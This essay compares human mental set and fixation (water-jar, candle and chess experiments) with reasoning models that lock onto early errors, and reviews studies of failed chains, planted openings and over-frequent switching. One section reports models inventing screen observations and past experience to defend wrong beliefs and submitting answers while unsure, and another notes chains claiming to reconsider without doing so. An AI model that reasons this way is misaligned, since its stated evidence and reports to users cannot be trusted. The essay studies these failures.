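# Do long reasoning chains entrench errors the way mental set entrenches human fixation?

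## Mental set in people and chains of thought in models

Mental set is a readiness to use a familiar method that keeps a person from seeing a better one. Psychologists also call it the Einstellung effect, from the German word for attitude. They have studied it since the 1920s, mostly by giving people puzzles and recording which solutions they miss. Fixation is a broader term for staying with an approach that is not working, whatever the cause.

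Language models may have a similar problem. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long text, called a chain of thought or simply a chain, as they work toward an answer. A chain sometimes opens with a false assumption or an unsuitable method, called a wrong commitment here, and the rest of the chain builds on it. Lock-in occurs when a wrong commitment persists to the final answer even though the model had room to revise it. Researchers disagree about how often lock-in happens and whether longer chains make it more likely. The comparison with people has limits, because the human experiments did not all measure the same thing and only some of them resemble what may go wrong inside a chain.

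### The water jars

Abraham Luchins, an American psychologist, published the best-known experiment on mental set in 1942. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, traces the design to unpublished experiments that two researchers in Berlin, Zener and Duncker, ran between 1925 and 1930. They had people solve a series of problems in one way, then gave them a test problem with an obvious, simple solution. People usually overlooked it and applied the method they had just practised.

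In his version, Luchins asked people to imagine three jars, A, B and C, and as much water as they liked. Each jar had a known capacity but no markings, so the only way to measure out a target amount was to fill jars to the brim and pour from one into another. In an early problem, the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units and the target was 100. The solution is to fill B, pour off enough to fill A once (which leaves 106) and then enough to fill C twice (which leaves 100), or B − A − 2C. Several more problems followed, with different numbers but the same formula.

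The problems then changed. The table shows the results of applying the practised formula and a much shorter one, A − C, to three problems from Luchins's original list. *同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (2006), a Japanese study of the jar task, reprints the full list.

| Jars A, B, C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | A − C gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
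| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

The practised formula and a shorter one both work with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units, but the shorter one takes a single pour. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units, the practised formula fails, and a person has to find the shorter one.

*Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that more than 80% of the people who had done the practice problems missed the short method when both methods worked. On the problem that the practised formula could not solve, 64% of them failed, compared with 5% of a group who had skipped the practice. Many of those who failed said the problem had no solution.

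The problem with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units is the better test of the two, because the habit stops people from solving it. Where the long method works, a person who uses it still gets the right answer, and Shulman pointed out that someone with practice can run through it in a few seconds. Stopping to look for a shortcut would probably take longer, so missing the shortcut may be a sensible way to save time rather than a kind of blindness.

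It is also where later results have varied most. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 undergraduates 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems, followed by Luchins's own test problems. With no practice, 76% of the students used the short method on both of the first two test problems. A single practice problem cut that to 22%, and after ten nobody did. On the problem that the practised formula can't solve, though, every student succeeded after five practice problems, roughly the number Luchins had used, and after ten. The success rate dropped only after 20 practice problems, to 75%, and was 43% after 40.

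Crooks and McNeil found that practice beyond the first problem made a large difference, contrary to what Luchins had believed. It is less clear why their students did so much better than his after similar practice. Time pressure may be part of the reason, since Luchins found that hurried people stuck to the long method more, but Crooks and McNeil's groups were also small, with about a dozen students each. The safest reading is that a little practice is enough to make people miss a shortcut, but it takes more practice, or worse conditions, to make them fail outright.

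### Duncker's candle

In 1935 Duncker, one of the two Berlin experimenters, published a study of problem solving that contains an equally famous puzzle. A person receives a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and has to attach the candle to a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. People find this hard, but they do better if they are given the box empty, with the tacks beside it.

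In functional fixedness, as *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* explains, familiarity with an object's usual use keeps people from considering other uses. Participants in the candle experiment needed no practice beforehand to show this effect, because everyone already knows that boxes hold things, and a box full of tacks brings that use to mind.

### Chess masters and the smothered mate

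People in the jar experiments had only just learned the trick, and real expertise might protect against mental set. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested this with chess players, whose competition ratings measure skill unusually precisely. They adapted an experiment by Saariluoma in which most players missed a quicker win after practising a slower one. Those players might not have known the quicker win, so mental set may not have been why they missed it.

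The researchers used a position in which White can force checkmate in two ways. Both begin with a queen check on e6 that drives Black's king into the corner at h8. The familiar way is the smothered mate, a pattern that players learn early. White gives a series of knight checks and then sacrifices the queen next to the king, and the black rook that captures it fills the king's last escape square. The knight returns to f7 and gives mate on the fifth move. The less familiar way takes only three moves. After the opening check, the queen moves to h6 and threatens mate on both h7 and g7, and Black cannot stop both threats.

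A second version of the position differed only in having one black bishop on h5 instead of c6. From h5 the bishop guards f7, so the smothered mate no longer works, but the three-move mate still does. Like the problem with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units, this version shows whether a person can find the better solution when the familiar one doesn't work.

The players had no practice problems, since they knew the smothered mate already. The researchers asked them to find the shortest way to win, set no time limit, and had them think aloud. Every player saw the smothered mate first. Every player then looked for something shorter. Those who did not find it went on to the second version, and a group of weaker players tried the second version only. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, summarize how many found the three-move mate:

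| Skill level | Standard deviations above the average player | Smothered mate possible | Smothered mate blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Master | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

Ignorance can't explain the misses, because every expert found the three-move mate when no more familiar solution was available (right-hand column). Masters did about as well with the smothered mate on the board as Class B players did without it, and the comparison is similar at the other levels. The familiar solution thus lowered the experts' performance by roughly three standard deviations of skill, a gap so wide that the weaker player would almost never win a game. The groups were small (the 18% represents two Masters), so the overall pattern is more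 reliable than the individual percentages.

Greater skill did help. The Grandmasters, who rank above all the players in the table, saw the smothered mate first like everyone else, and then all found the shorter one without searching for longer. Players who succeeded needed a median of 7 to 10 seconds after spotting the smothered mate, and players who failed gave up after 8 or 9. Bilalić and colleagues repeated the experiment with more ordinary positions, asking only for the best move, and experts again missed moves that they found once the familiar alternative was gone.

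Other experts badly underestimated this effect. The researchers showed 12 of them both solutions and asked how many players would find the shorter one. The experts guessed that 59% of Candidate Masters would find it, but none did.

The players said they had looked for a shorter mate and not found one, which did not explain why they failed. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) therefore recorded eye movements. They gave each new group of Candidate Masters one version of the position and compared how long the players looked at the squares that matter only for the smothered mate (f7, g8 and g5) and at those that matter only for the shorter one (b2, h6, h7 and g7).

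As before, the players found the three-move mate only when the smothered mate was impossible, and then all of them found it. Those who could play the smothered mate all said that they had searched for something better, but throughout that search they looked mostly at the smothered-mate squares and spent little time on the squares needed for the three-move mate. The other players looked at both sets of squares about equally at first, then turned to those for the three-move mate shortly before announcing the solution.

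The researchers conclude that a person's first idea steers what they look at next, so the search mostly turns up more support for it. The players were unaware of this. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, describe telling players afterwards that the quick mate had been there in the earlier position too. "No, it is impossible," one replied, and insisted that it must have been a different problem.

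The familiar idea also slowed experts after it had stopped being useful. Experts who started with the blocked version solved it in 37 seconds on average. Experts of similar strength who had already worked on the other version took 78 seconds, even though they had seen almost the same position before.

The chess results have an important limit, however, because the smothered mate wins the game. The players held on to a good answer and missed a better one, with no sign on the board that anything was wrong. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eyes of novices and experts on positions where the familiar move was either good but second-best or a blunder. Players who chose the second-best move kept looking at it throughout. When the move was a blunder, all of the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and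 their eyes gradually moved away from it. People do let go of a first idea when they can see that it fails. Whether a model holds on to a wrong commitment or drops it probably depends on how visible the mistake is from inside the chain.

### How a reasoning model writes a chain

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. Then the whole process repeats with the longer text as input. If x stands for the problem and t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on for the tokens of the chain, the probability of a particular chain is

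P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

Each factor depends on the problem and on every token before it, so the probability of everything later in a chain depends on its opening part, or prefix. In the ordinary setup, the model also cannot erase earlier steps. It can write that a step was wrong, but that step remains part of the input for each new token.

Suppose a model must measure 25 units using jars A, B and C, which hold 28, 76 and 3 units. Its chain opens with a plan to use B − A − 2C, and a few lines later it arrives at 42. The model might then recheck the arithmetic, adjust the formula by pouring off more of the small jar, or drop the plan and try the jars in pairs. Each of these continuations has some probability given the same prefix, so the way a model generates text does not by itself settle whether chains lock in a bad plan. Dependence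 on earlier text can carry the plan forward, but it also allows the model to respond to the mismatch between 42 and 25 once both numbers are in the text.

Training mostly determines which continuation is likely. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. To turn it into a reasoning model, they then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The model writes many chains for a problem with a known answer, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens in successful chains more probable and those in unsuccessful chains less probable. Developers may add other signals, such as a penalty for excessive length, but in the simplest version the reward depends only on the final answer. A chain that goes wrong, recovers and reaches the correct answer therefore receives the same reward as one that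 never went wrong.

This kind of training rewards checking and backtracking when they correct answers that would otherwise have been wrong, but it also rewards going straight to a standard method whenever that method works, which is likely on most problems. The effect of length is also unclear, because each further step gives the model another chance to revise a mistake but may also add more text that assumes the mistake is correct.

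The players in the chess study sincerely reported looking for alternatives, but their eye movements showed little sign of it. A model can likewise write that it is taking a fresh look at the problem, then reuse its original assumption for several paragraphs. Such a statement is weak evidence that the model reconsidered anything. A better test is whether the steps after it depend on something new.

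### Three kinds of set in a model

"Mental set" in a language model can refer to a habit from training, a habit picked up from the prompt, or a commitment made earlier in the chain of thought. The human experiments correspond only roughly to these.

A model already has habits from training before it sees a problem. If a puzzle closely resembles a famous one, the model may give the famous solution even when a changed detail means it no longer applies. The chess study is the nearest human equivalent in terms of where the first idea comes from, since the players knew the smothered mate from years of play. *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition*, a psychological study, calls this long-term mental set. Duncker's candle problem is mostly an example of this too, although the tacks in the box act as a cue within the problem itself.

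A model can pick up a habit from examples in its prompt. If a user shows it five solved jar problems that all use B − A − 2C, the model may apply the formula to a sixth problem that has a shorter solution or that the formula cannot solve. This is almost exactly Luchins's design, and psychologists would call the habit a short-term set. The difference is that Luchins's participants were learning as they went along, whereas examples in a prompt don't change the model's trained parameters, only the text on which its next tokens depend.

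A commitment within the chain can begin with a misread condition, an arithmetic slip or an unlucky choice among several plausible first steps, even without misleading examples or a strong prior habit. The same model might start differently if run again on the same prompt. The closest human parallel is the later part of the chess study, when the players had already thought of the smothered mate and their eyes kept returning to it while they believed they were looking for something else. Luchins's last problem is also relevant because the method people held on to there was wrong.

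The question of whether long reasoning chains entrench errors is mainly about commitments within the chain, because only these start in text that the model itself has written. They can be hard to tell apart from other causes of error, but running the same problem many times helps. If nearly every chain makes the same mistake, a habit from training is a likely cause, although the problem may also just be too hard for the model. If only some of the chains fail, and most of those share a bad first step, a commitment within the chain becomes more plausible. Researchers can test this more directly with a forced beginning, in which the model must continue from a prefix that they have chosen. They keep the problem the same, change only the opening and measure how often the model still reaches the right answer.

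The kinds can also combine. In the chess study, long experience supplied the first idea, which then shaped the search. Similarly, a habit from training may supply the first step of a chain, and that step then becomes a commitment for the rest of the chain. Deleting the chain and starting again would remove the commitment but not the habit, so the new chain might well open the same way.

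## The case that long chains lock onto an early error

On this view, long chains are risky because the later steps take an early wrong assumption for granted. Rechecking does little good because the checks rest on the same assumption as the original work. Suppose a solution to a geometry problem wrongly assumes that the corners of a polygon all lie on one circle. The angles calculated from that assumption will agree with one another, so the model could spend thousands more tokens going over the arithmetic without finding the mistake.

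Locking onto an early error can explain many failures only if most wrong answers grow out of an identifiable mistake and that mistake survives the model's attempts to check its work. Researchers have looked for both by reading failed chains. They have also planted bad openings in chains to test whether the opening itself causes the failure. Nearly all of this work uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. Companies with closed models seldom release full chains, so much less is known about how the strongest models fail.

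### Traps in failed chains

In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (January 2026), Chen, Yu and colleagues split chains into segments of about a paragraph and looked for the earliest segment with a "thinking trap", their term for a false assumption, unjustified leap or improper simplification that substantially restricts the reasoning after it. A small slip in arithmetic does not count. The mistaken circle is one of their examples. The model assumed it in segment 12 and never got back to the polygon's real, irregular shape.

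They collected 484 wrong answers to hard math problems from four models released in 2025, and found a trap in 89% of them. The table gives the results by model. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Parameters | Wrong answers | Share with a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | 169 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 8 billion | 121 | 92% |
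| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 108 | 87% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 86 | 80% |

Traps tended to come early. The first fifth of the chain contained 44.4% of them, compared with the 20% expected if they were spread evenly, though more than half came later.

Another language model, GLM-4.7, did the labeling. It received the problem, the numbered segments and the correct answer, with instructions to identify exactly one trap or report that there was none. It then listed later segments in which the reasoning model expressed doubt about the trap, tried a different approach or checked something that depended on the trap. Two people checked 100 of these labels, with 93% agreement.

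The 89% is less surprising than it looks, because any wrong answer to a math problem has a first mistake somewhere, and a judge given the right answer and told to find a trap will usually settle on one. The judgment that this mistake constrained everything after it is more informative, but it is also the hardest to verify by reading. The labels also contain some noise. When Chen and colleagues prepared a larger set of chains for training, they discarded 406 of 4,680 because the judge had marked them as trapped to the end even though their final answers were right.

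The 89% also describes only failures, so it doesn't measure how often a trap leads to failure. In the training set, on problems that three of the four models had solved, 313 of the 591 remaining chains contained a trap. There were 200 such problems, each with at most one wrong chain, so at least 113 chains fell into a trap and still reached the right answer. Models do sometimes escape traps, at least on problems of moderate difficulty.

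Chen and colleagues measured how hard the traps were to escape. They cut each chain off at points after the trap, preferably where the model was already doubting or checking its work, and had the model write 36 new continuations. The escape rate, the share of continuations that reached the right answer, was 16–20% for traps in the first fifth of a chain and 10–11% for traps in the last fifth. Early traps were somewhat easier to escape, probably because the model had more room left to notice them. This fits poorly with the idea that a mistake is hard to correct because it came first.

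Still, even for the early traps, at least four in five continuations failed, and many of them started from a point where the model had just expressed doubt. Some would have failed anyway because the problems were hard, but the success rate rose when the researchers also deleted the trap.

### Beliefs that survive questioning

A model working on a math problem usually gets no outside sign that something has gone wrong. In *TuringSpace* (November 2026), Ding, Zhai and colleagues studied models that do get such signs. They built 125 spatial CAPTCHAs, web puzzles meant to tell people from programs. A model solves them by clicking and dragging on a real page, and it sees a new screenshot after each action. People solve 94% of them.

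Three open-weight models from 2026, Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters), Qwen3.8-Max (2.4 trillion) and Qwen3.8-27B (27 billion), failed 293 of their 375 attempts at one version of these puzzles. All three reason at length. The median failed attempt used about 11,600 reasoning tokens over six steps, and the longest used about 202,000. The researchers could analyze these attempts because the full reasoning of open-weight models is available.

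The researchers first read a sample by hand and concluded that each failure came from one wrong belief about the screen or the task, which is a wrong commitment in the sense used here. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, then labeled every attempt with access to the complete reasoning, the actions, the cause of the failure and the correct solution. One researcher checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 92% of them.

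In 68% of the failed attempts, the wrong belief appeared within the first two steps, by which point the median attempt had used 18% of its reasoning tokens. The belief was questioned at some point in 89.4% of attempts but abandoned in only 7.5%. The 89.4% is a broad count that includes attempts in which the right alternative merely came up in some form. A few of the attempts that abandoned the belief replaced it with a different mistake.

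In 58 attempts, the model went much further, working out most or all of the correct solution and supporting it with an observation or a calculation. In 36 of those, it then went back to its first belief. Most of the other 22 ended with the correct belief, but almost always because the screen had shown that the puzzle could no longer be solved. In one, Kimi K3 had to keep toys out of the path of a robot vacuum. It didn't realize that the robot was about to bounce off a wall until the robot had swallowed a ball.

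In one of the 36, Kimi K3 argued itself out of a correct answer. The puzzle was to work out where a red crate would land after four moves across a stack of blocks. Kimi K3 misjudged the length of one block and the height of another, and settled on a teal square. Much later it recalculated the landing position, got the correct blue square and wrote that its conclusion had flipped. It then rejected the blue square because it seemed to be at the wrong height. That judgment relied on the height it had misread earlier, so the original error led it to reject the correct answer.

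Qwen3.8-Max did something similar when it had to pick the three toys behind a red cylinder. It first mistook a purple ball on top of the cylinder for one of them. It then considered that the ball might be on top, and noted that this would leave exactly three toys behind the cylinder, as the puzzle required. But it wrote, "I recall in these toy CAPTCHAs, stacking doesn't happen," which nothing on the screen supported, and picked the ball.

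Ding and colleagues looked for three kinds of behavior that keep a wrong belief in place. The model may report seeing something that fits the belief but is not in the screenshot. It may appeal to made-up experience of how such puzzles work, as with the purple ball. Or it may submit an answer while unsure, hoping for feedback or a second try. The table shows how many attempts contained each behavior at least once. The last two columns compare the quarter of each model's attempts that had the least reasoning with the quarter that had the most.

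| Behavior | All 293 | Never questioned the belief (31) | Worked out the solution, then rejected it (36) | Shortest quarter | Longest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up observation | 74% | 55% | 86% | 58% | 85% |
| Made-up experience | 66% | 16% | 89% | 41% | 85% |
| Submission while unsure | 55% | 32% | 81% | 36% | 74% |

The researchers conclude that long reasoning defends the wrong belief instead of testing it. The last two columns support this less strongly than they seem to, because a longer attempt has more chances to contain any given behavior. If made-up observations occurred at a constant rate and 58% of short attempts had at least one, the share among attempts twice as long would be 1 − (1 − 0.58)² = 82%, close to the 85% in the table. The other two increases would need attempts three to four times as long, which is quite possible when lengths vary so much. The longest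 attempts may therefore be no worse per page than the shortest, but they contain more false evidence in total, and all of it becomes input for later steps.

The 7.5% also shows only that the 293 failed attempts seldom contain a correction. That is partly true by definition, because a model that catches its mistake in time will usually solve the puzzle, and its attempt then isn't counted. The figure therefore doesn't measure how likely a model is to drop a wrong belief.

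Poor visual perception could also explain some of the persistence. The most common made-up observation was a second look that repeated the first misreading. If a model can't tell from a screenshot whether a wall blocks a path, it will probably get the same wrong answer each time it looks, with or without its earlier text. Misread screenshots also accounted for 57% of the failures of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, which are closed models and were the three strongest in the study. One of them straightened a crooked photo, checked the result, judged it level and submitted it, though it was three degrees off.

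The 36 attempts in which the model rejected a correct solution are harder to explain this way, because it had already found the answer. They are the study's best evidence of lock-in, though they make up only about an eighth of the failures.

### Planting a bad opening

Reading failed chains cannot show whether an early mistake caused the failure or whether the problem was too hard and caused both. Making the model continue from a chosen opening is a better way to test this.

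Luo, Du and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (May 2025). They gave three open-weight models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition. Each model answered every problem 32 times. For each model, they picked ten problems that it got right only some of the time and took one wrong chain from each. They kept the first 15% of each chain and had the model continue from there 16 times.

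When models continued from the opening of a wrong chain, their accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when they started the chain themselves. Luo and colleagues call this the prefix dominance trap. The models could solve all of these problems, so lack of ability doesn't fully explain the failures, and they still had 85% of a typical chain left in which to recover. Many continuations did recover, though. Even when the openings from wrong chains were twice as long, 29% of the 14-billion-parameter model's continuations reached the right answer.

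A bad opening in this experiment is one taken from a chain that later failed, and it need not contain the mistake that made the chain fail. In one published example, the problem asks for the greatest number that is smaller than the squared diagonal of every rhombus whose corners lie on a given hyperbola. That is a lower bound, but the planted opening set out to find an upper one. The model's continuation switched to the lower bound but got 80 instead of 480, so the final answer was wrong even though the model had dropped the opening's most obvious error.

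A good opening made a correct answer considerably more likely but did not guarantee it. When the 14-billion-parameter model started from the first 15% of a correct chain, it reached the right answer in 74% of continuations, and the other 26% went wrong later.

In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) varied the length of the flawed opening that a model had to continue. They took wrong chains on the same competition from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters), kept the first 0, 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 tokens, and sampled 16 continuations each time. Accuracy fell as the flawed opening got longer, even though the model had ample room to continue. The researchers call this tunnel vision.

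The researchers selected only chains that ended in a wrong answer. With none of such a chain to continue from, the model has its normal accuracy. Once the text it is given includes the final wrong answer, its accuracy is zero. Accuracy must therefore fall somewhere along the chain, even for a model that is good at catching mistakes, so the interesting result is how soon it falls. In this model, the decline was already visible within the first 1,600 tokens, when most of the available budget was still unused.

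Wen and colleagues also point out that a single chain soon stopped improving with a larger token budget, while a vote among several separate chains did better with the same total number of tokens. This suggests the model could often have found the answer from a different start, which fits the lock-in view. It does not show what went wrong in the single chains.

### When only the first step is wrong

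In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the first step of the chain. They sampled 64 chains for each of 60 AIME problems from two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B. These models often write "Alternatively" when they change direction, so the researchers treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step. To judge whether that step was right, they made the model stop there and give an answer.

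The comparison covers only problems that a model solved on some attempts but not others. The 7-billion-parameter model's final accuracy on these was 40 points lower on average when the first step had led to a wrong answer. The gap was 43 points on the hardest third of the difficulty scale and 33 on the easiest. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. Comparing problems of similar difficulty largely rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that hard problems produce both bad first steps and bad answers. Some of the gap could still come from differences between problems within a group.

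The next experiment is more convincing because the researchers changed the opening themselves. They took the summary that a model writes at the end of a correct chain, removed the sentences that state the final answer, and used the rest as the first step of a new chain. They left the working intact in one version, and in the other they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. In both versions they then added the word "Alternatively", which invites a change of direction, and let the model continue.

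| Model | Accuracy with the original step | Accuracy with the altered step | Tokens written with the original step | Tokens written with the altered step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 946 | 1,120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 7,930 | 8,087 |

The altered step contained everything the models needed to solve the problem, but one number in it did not follow from the rest. They could have found the error by redoing the last part of the calculation. Yet the 7-billion-parameter model went from nearly always right to mostly wrong, and both models wrote only slightly more than before. They probably often accepted the altered number without recalculating it.

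This is the largest effect in any of these experiments, but it comes from the least natural setup. A polished solution with one wrong number looks more trustworthy than the tentative opening of an ordinary chain, and it leaves less for the model to work out. The test shows how readily these models build on text that looks finished, but it is weaker evidence of how they handle their own false starts.

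Liao and colleagues then built a benchmark, LaBoR, from more realistic mistakes. They had the 7-billion-parameter model write first steps for 100 competition problems and kept the steps that led it to a wrong answer. They removed any step from which that model or its 14-billion-parameter relative could recover, since the mistake was apparently too easy to fix. Keeping one step per problem left 53. They gave these steps to eight open-weight models as the start of their own chains and compared the results with those on the same problems without the planted step.

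Seven of the eight models did worse, by 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points, or roughly two to six more wrong answers on the 53 problems. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing and had the best score, 47.2%. The losses were far smaller than in the experiment with altered numbers, even though the researchers had selected mistakes that two models failed to correct. This may be partly because the problems were very hard, so the models had fewer correct answers to lose.

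One comparison in LaBoR suggests that more training in reasoning does not necessarily help models recover from an early error. Skywork-OR1-32B and Light-R1-32B-DS are further-trained versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and both solved many more problems than the original when they started from scratch. But when they had to begin with a wrong step, they lost 9.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 3.7 for the original. They kept most of their advantage, but the added training seems to have improved how they solve problems more than how they recover from a bad start.

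Closed models are difficult to test this way. The planted step has to go inside the chain, where the model treats it as its own earlier reasoning, but the companies' interfaces generally let outsiders add text only to the user's message. Liao and colleagues put the step there for OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from 2025, and the results did not follow the same pattern. A model may treat a flawed step in a message as part of the question or as a distraction, so the discrepancy is weak evidence about lock-in. The evidence from forced beginnings in math therefore comes almost entirely from open-weight models of 2025. Most of them had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the one much larger model was unaffected.

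### Grid puzzles, guessing games and code

In *TopoBench* (March 2026), Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues combined both methods by reading failed chains and then planting the mistakes they had found. They used grid puzzles that depend on the layout of the whole board. In Bridges, for example, a player connects numbered islands so that each has as many bridges as its number and all the islands are linked. The researchers mainly studied DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model and the strongest in the study whose complete chains were available.

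GPT-5-mini labeled the mistakes in 455 failed chains and found premature commitment in 32% of them. Premature commitment here means committing to a provably incorrect position and sticking with it for at least three steps. This is much lower than the 89% for thinking traps, mainly because the definition is stricter and GPT-5-mini could choose among eleven kinds of mistake. In 76% of the failed chains, the model explicitly gave up, asked for a solver or said it could not continue, rather than confidently defending a wrong answer.

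To find out which mistakes did harm, the researchers gave the model about the first 15% of a solution and had it finish the puzzle. The opening was correct in the comparison condition. To test premature commitment, they used an opening that went wrong at the first move but had not yet broken an obvious rule. Across 300 puzzles each, this lowered accuracy by 20.8 points on Bridges and 11.3 points on Undead, a puzzle about placing monsters among mirrors. The paper's introduction gives about 11 points for both. The correct opening gave the model little advantage over starting from scratch, so most of the drop seems to come from the wrong moves.

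In the same experiment, repeating the same moves was about as common in failed chains as premature commitment, at 33%. Yet planting this repetition in a chain had no measurable effect on accuracy, and neither did a longer opening made of repeated correct moves. For this model, then, the harm from a wrong commitment was not just an effect of extra text. Counting suspicious patterns in failed chains is therefore a poor way to find the cause of failure.

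Interactive tasks give a model more chances to recover, because each answer or test result brings new information. In *Query Your Way Out*, Cheng, Yang and Xu (October 2026) had models identify 960 specialized concepts by asking multiple-choice questions, with at most 15 rounds per concept. They read the chains of three open-weight reasoning models from 2025: GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. A good player would start with questions that divide the possibilities broadly, but these models often fixed on a few specific candidates at the start and then asked questions that could confirm them. If the right concept was not among the candidates, the answers did little to point the model toward it.

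The researchers did not count how often this happened, but the number of wrong final guesses fits the description. The table compares two of the reasoning models with related models that do not produce long chains.

| Model | Concepts identified | Wrong guesses per concept |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.4% | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek R1 (long reasoning) | 7.2% | 5.13 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 12.6% | 1.43 |
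| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (long reasoning) | 6.6% | 2.98 |

In both pairs, the model with long reasoning succeeded about half as often and made about twice as many wrong guesses. GPT-5, a closed reasoning model from 2025, did best of all, with 33.4% success and only 0.32 wrong guesses per concept. Training for long reasoning evidently doesn't necessarily produce this pattern.

Coding agents, which are language models that edit and run software in a series of steps, can also stay with a strategy after it has stopped working. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (November 2026), Yang, Liu and Sun use the term "tool-use detour" for a stretch in which an agent persists with an unproductive strategy despite feedback that warrants a change. In one example, an agent ran the same search three times in a row and moved on to testing the program only after a reminder.

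The experiment covered 1,350 attempts to fix 90 bugs in Python, C++ and Java, using the agent program SWE-agent with three language models. Some attempts ran without help, and in the others a monitoring program intervened when it detected trouble. Depending on the setting, agents meaningfully changed course after 62–91% of the justified interventions on detours. An agent that responds this often to a prompt is not completely locked in. But the agents fixed about as many bugs with interventions as without them, so abandoning an unproductive approach often did not lead them to one that worked.

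## The case that models change approach too readily

Some researchers see almost the reverse problem in long chains, that models often start with a good approach and abandon it before it has had time to work. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. If they are right, models need to stay with an approach longer, whereas the lock-in view implies that they need to abandon it sooner.

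### Good ideas dropped early

Wang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers from open-weight reasoning models, mainly QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from math competitions and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On average, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and contained 418% more switches between lines of thought.

A "thought" here is a stretch of reasoning that follows one idea, and a switch is the point where the model turns to another, often with the word "Alternatively". The researchers collected such phrases by hand from QwQ's responses. They then had another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, find the phrases in every response and decide which ones marked a real change of direction rather than a habit of style.

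More than 70% of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought, and many of these came early, which suggests that frequent switching does not always mean the model has no good ideas. To identify correct thoughts, the researchers gave each thought from a wrong answer to two other reasoning models, together with the problem and the correct answer. These judges tried to reach that answer from the thought and rated their confidence out of 2. A thought counted as correct if either judge gave it a 2. In one example, the model recognized within 411 tokens that two equations described ellipses, which was a workable start. It then went through 24 more thoughts over about 7,270 tokens and ended with a guess.

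The 70% figure is weak evidence because the judges sometimes accepted incorrect thoughts. When the researchers tested them on 90 thoughts whose correctness was known, the judges accepted 18% of the incorrect ones. If such mistakes were independent, a chain of six incorrect thoughts would have a 1 − 0.82⁶ = 70% chance of containing at least one that a judge called correct. QwQ's chains on the 2024 AIME had about 16 switching words on average. The judges also had the right answer, so they may have supplied the missing idea themselves.

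### Making a model stay with an idea

Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce switching directly. Before choosing each token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every candidate. Their penalty subtracts 3 from the logits of switching words during the first 600 tokens of each thought, which cuts the odds of such a word to about a twentieth (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The table shows the results on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

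| Model | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Switching words without penalty | Switching words with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

All three models improved, but their gains did not match their reductions in switching. DeepSeek-R1 used fewer than half as many switching words as before and gained one point. QwQ gained almost six points although it switched nearly as often as before. If premature switching caused most of DeepSeek-R1's errors, the penalty should have helped it more.

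Later results are no stronger. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried the penalty on four models, and average accuracy across four math and coding benchmarks rose by 0.05 to 1.75 points. But Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 62.1% to 58.3%.

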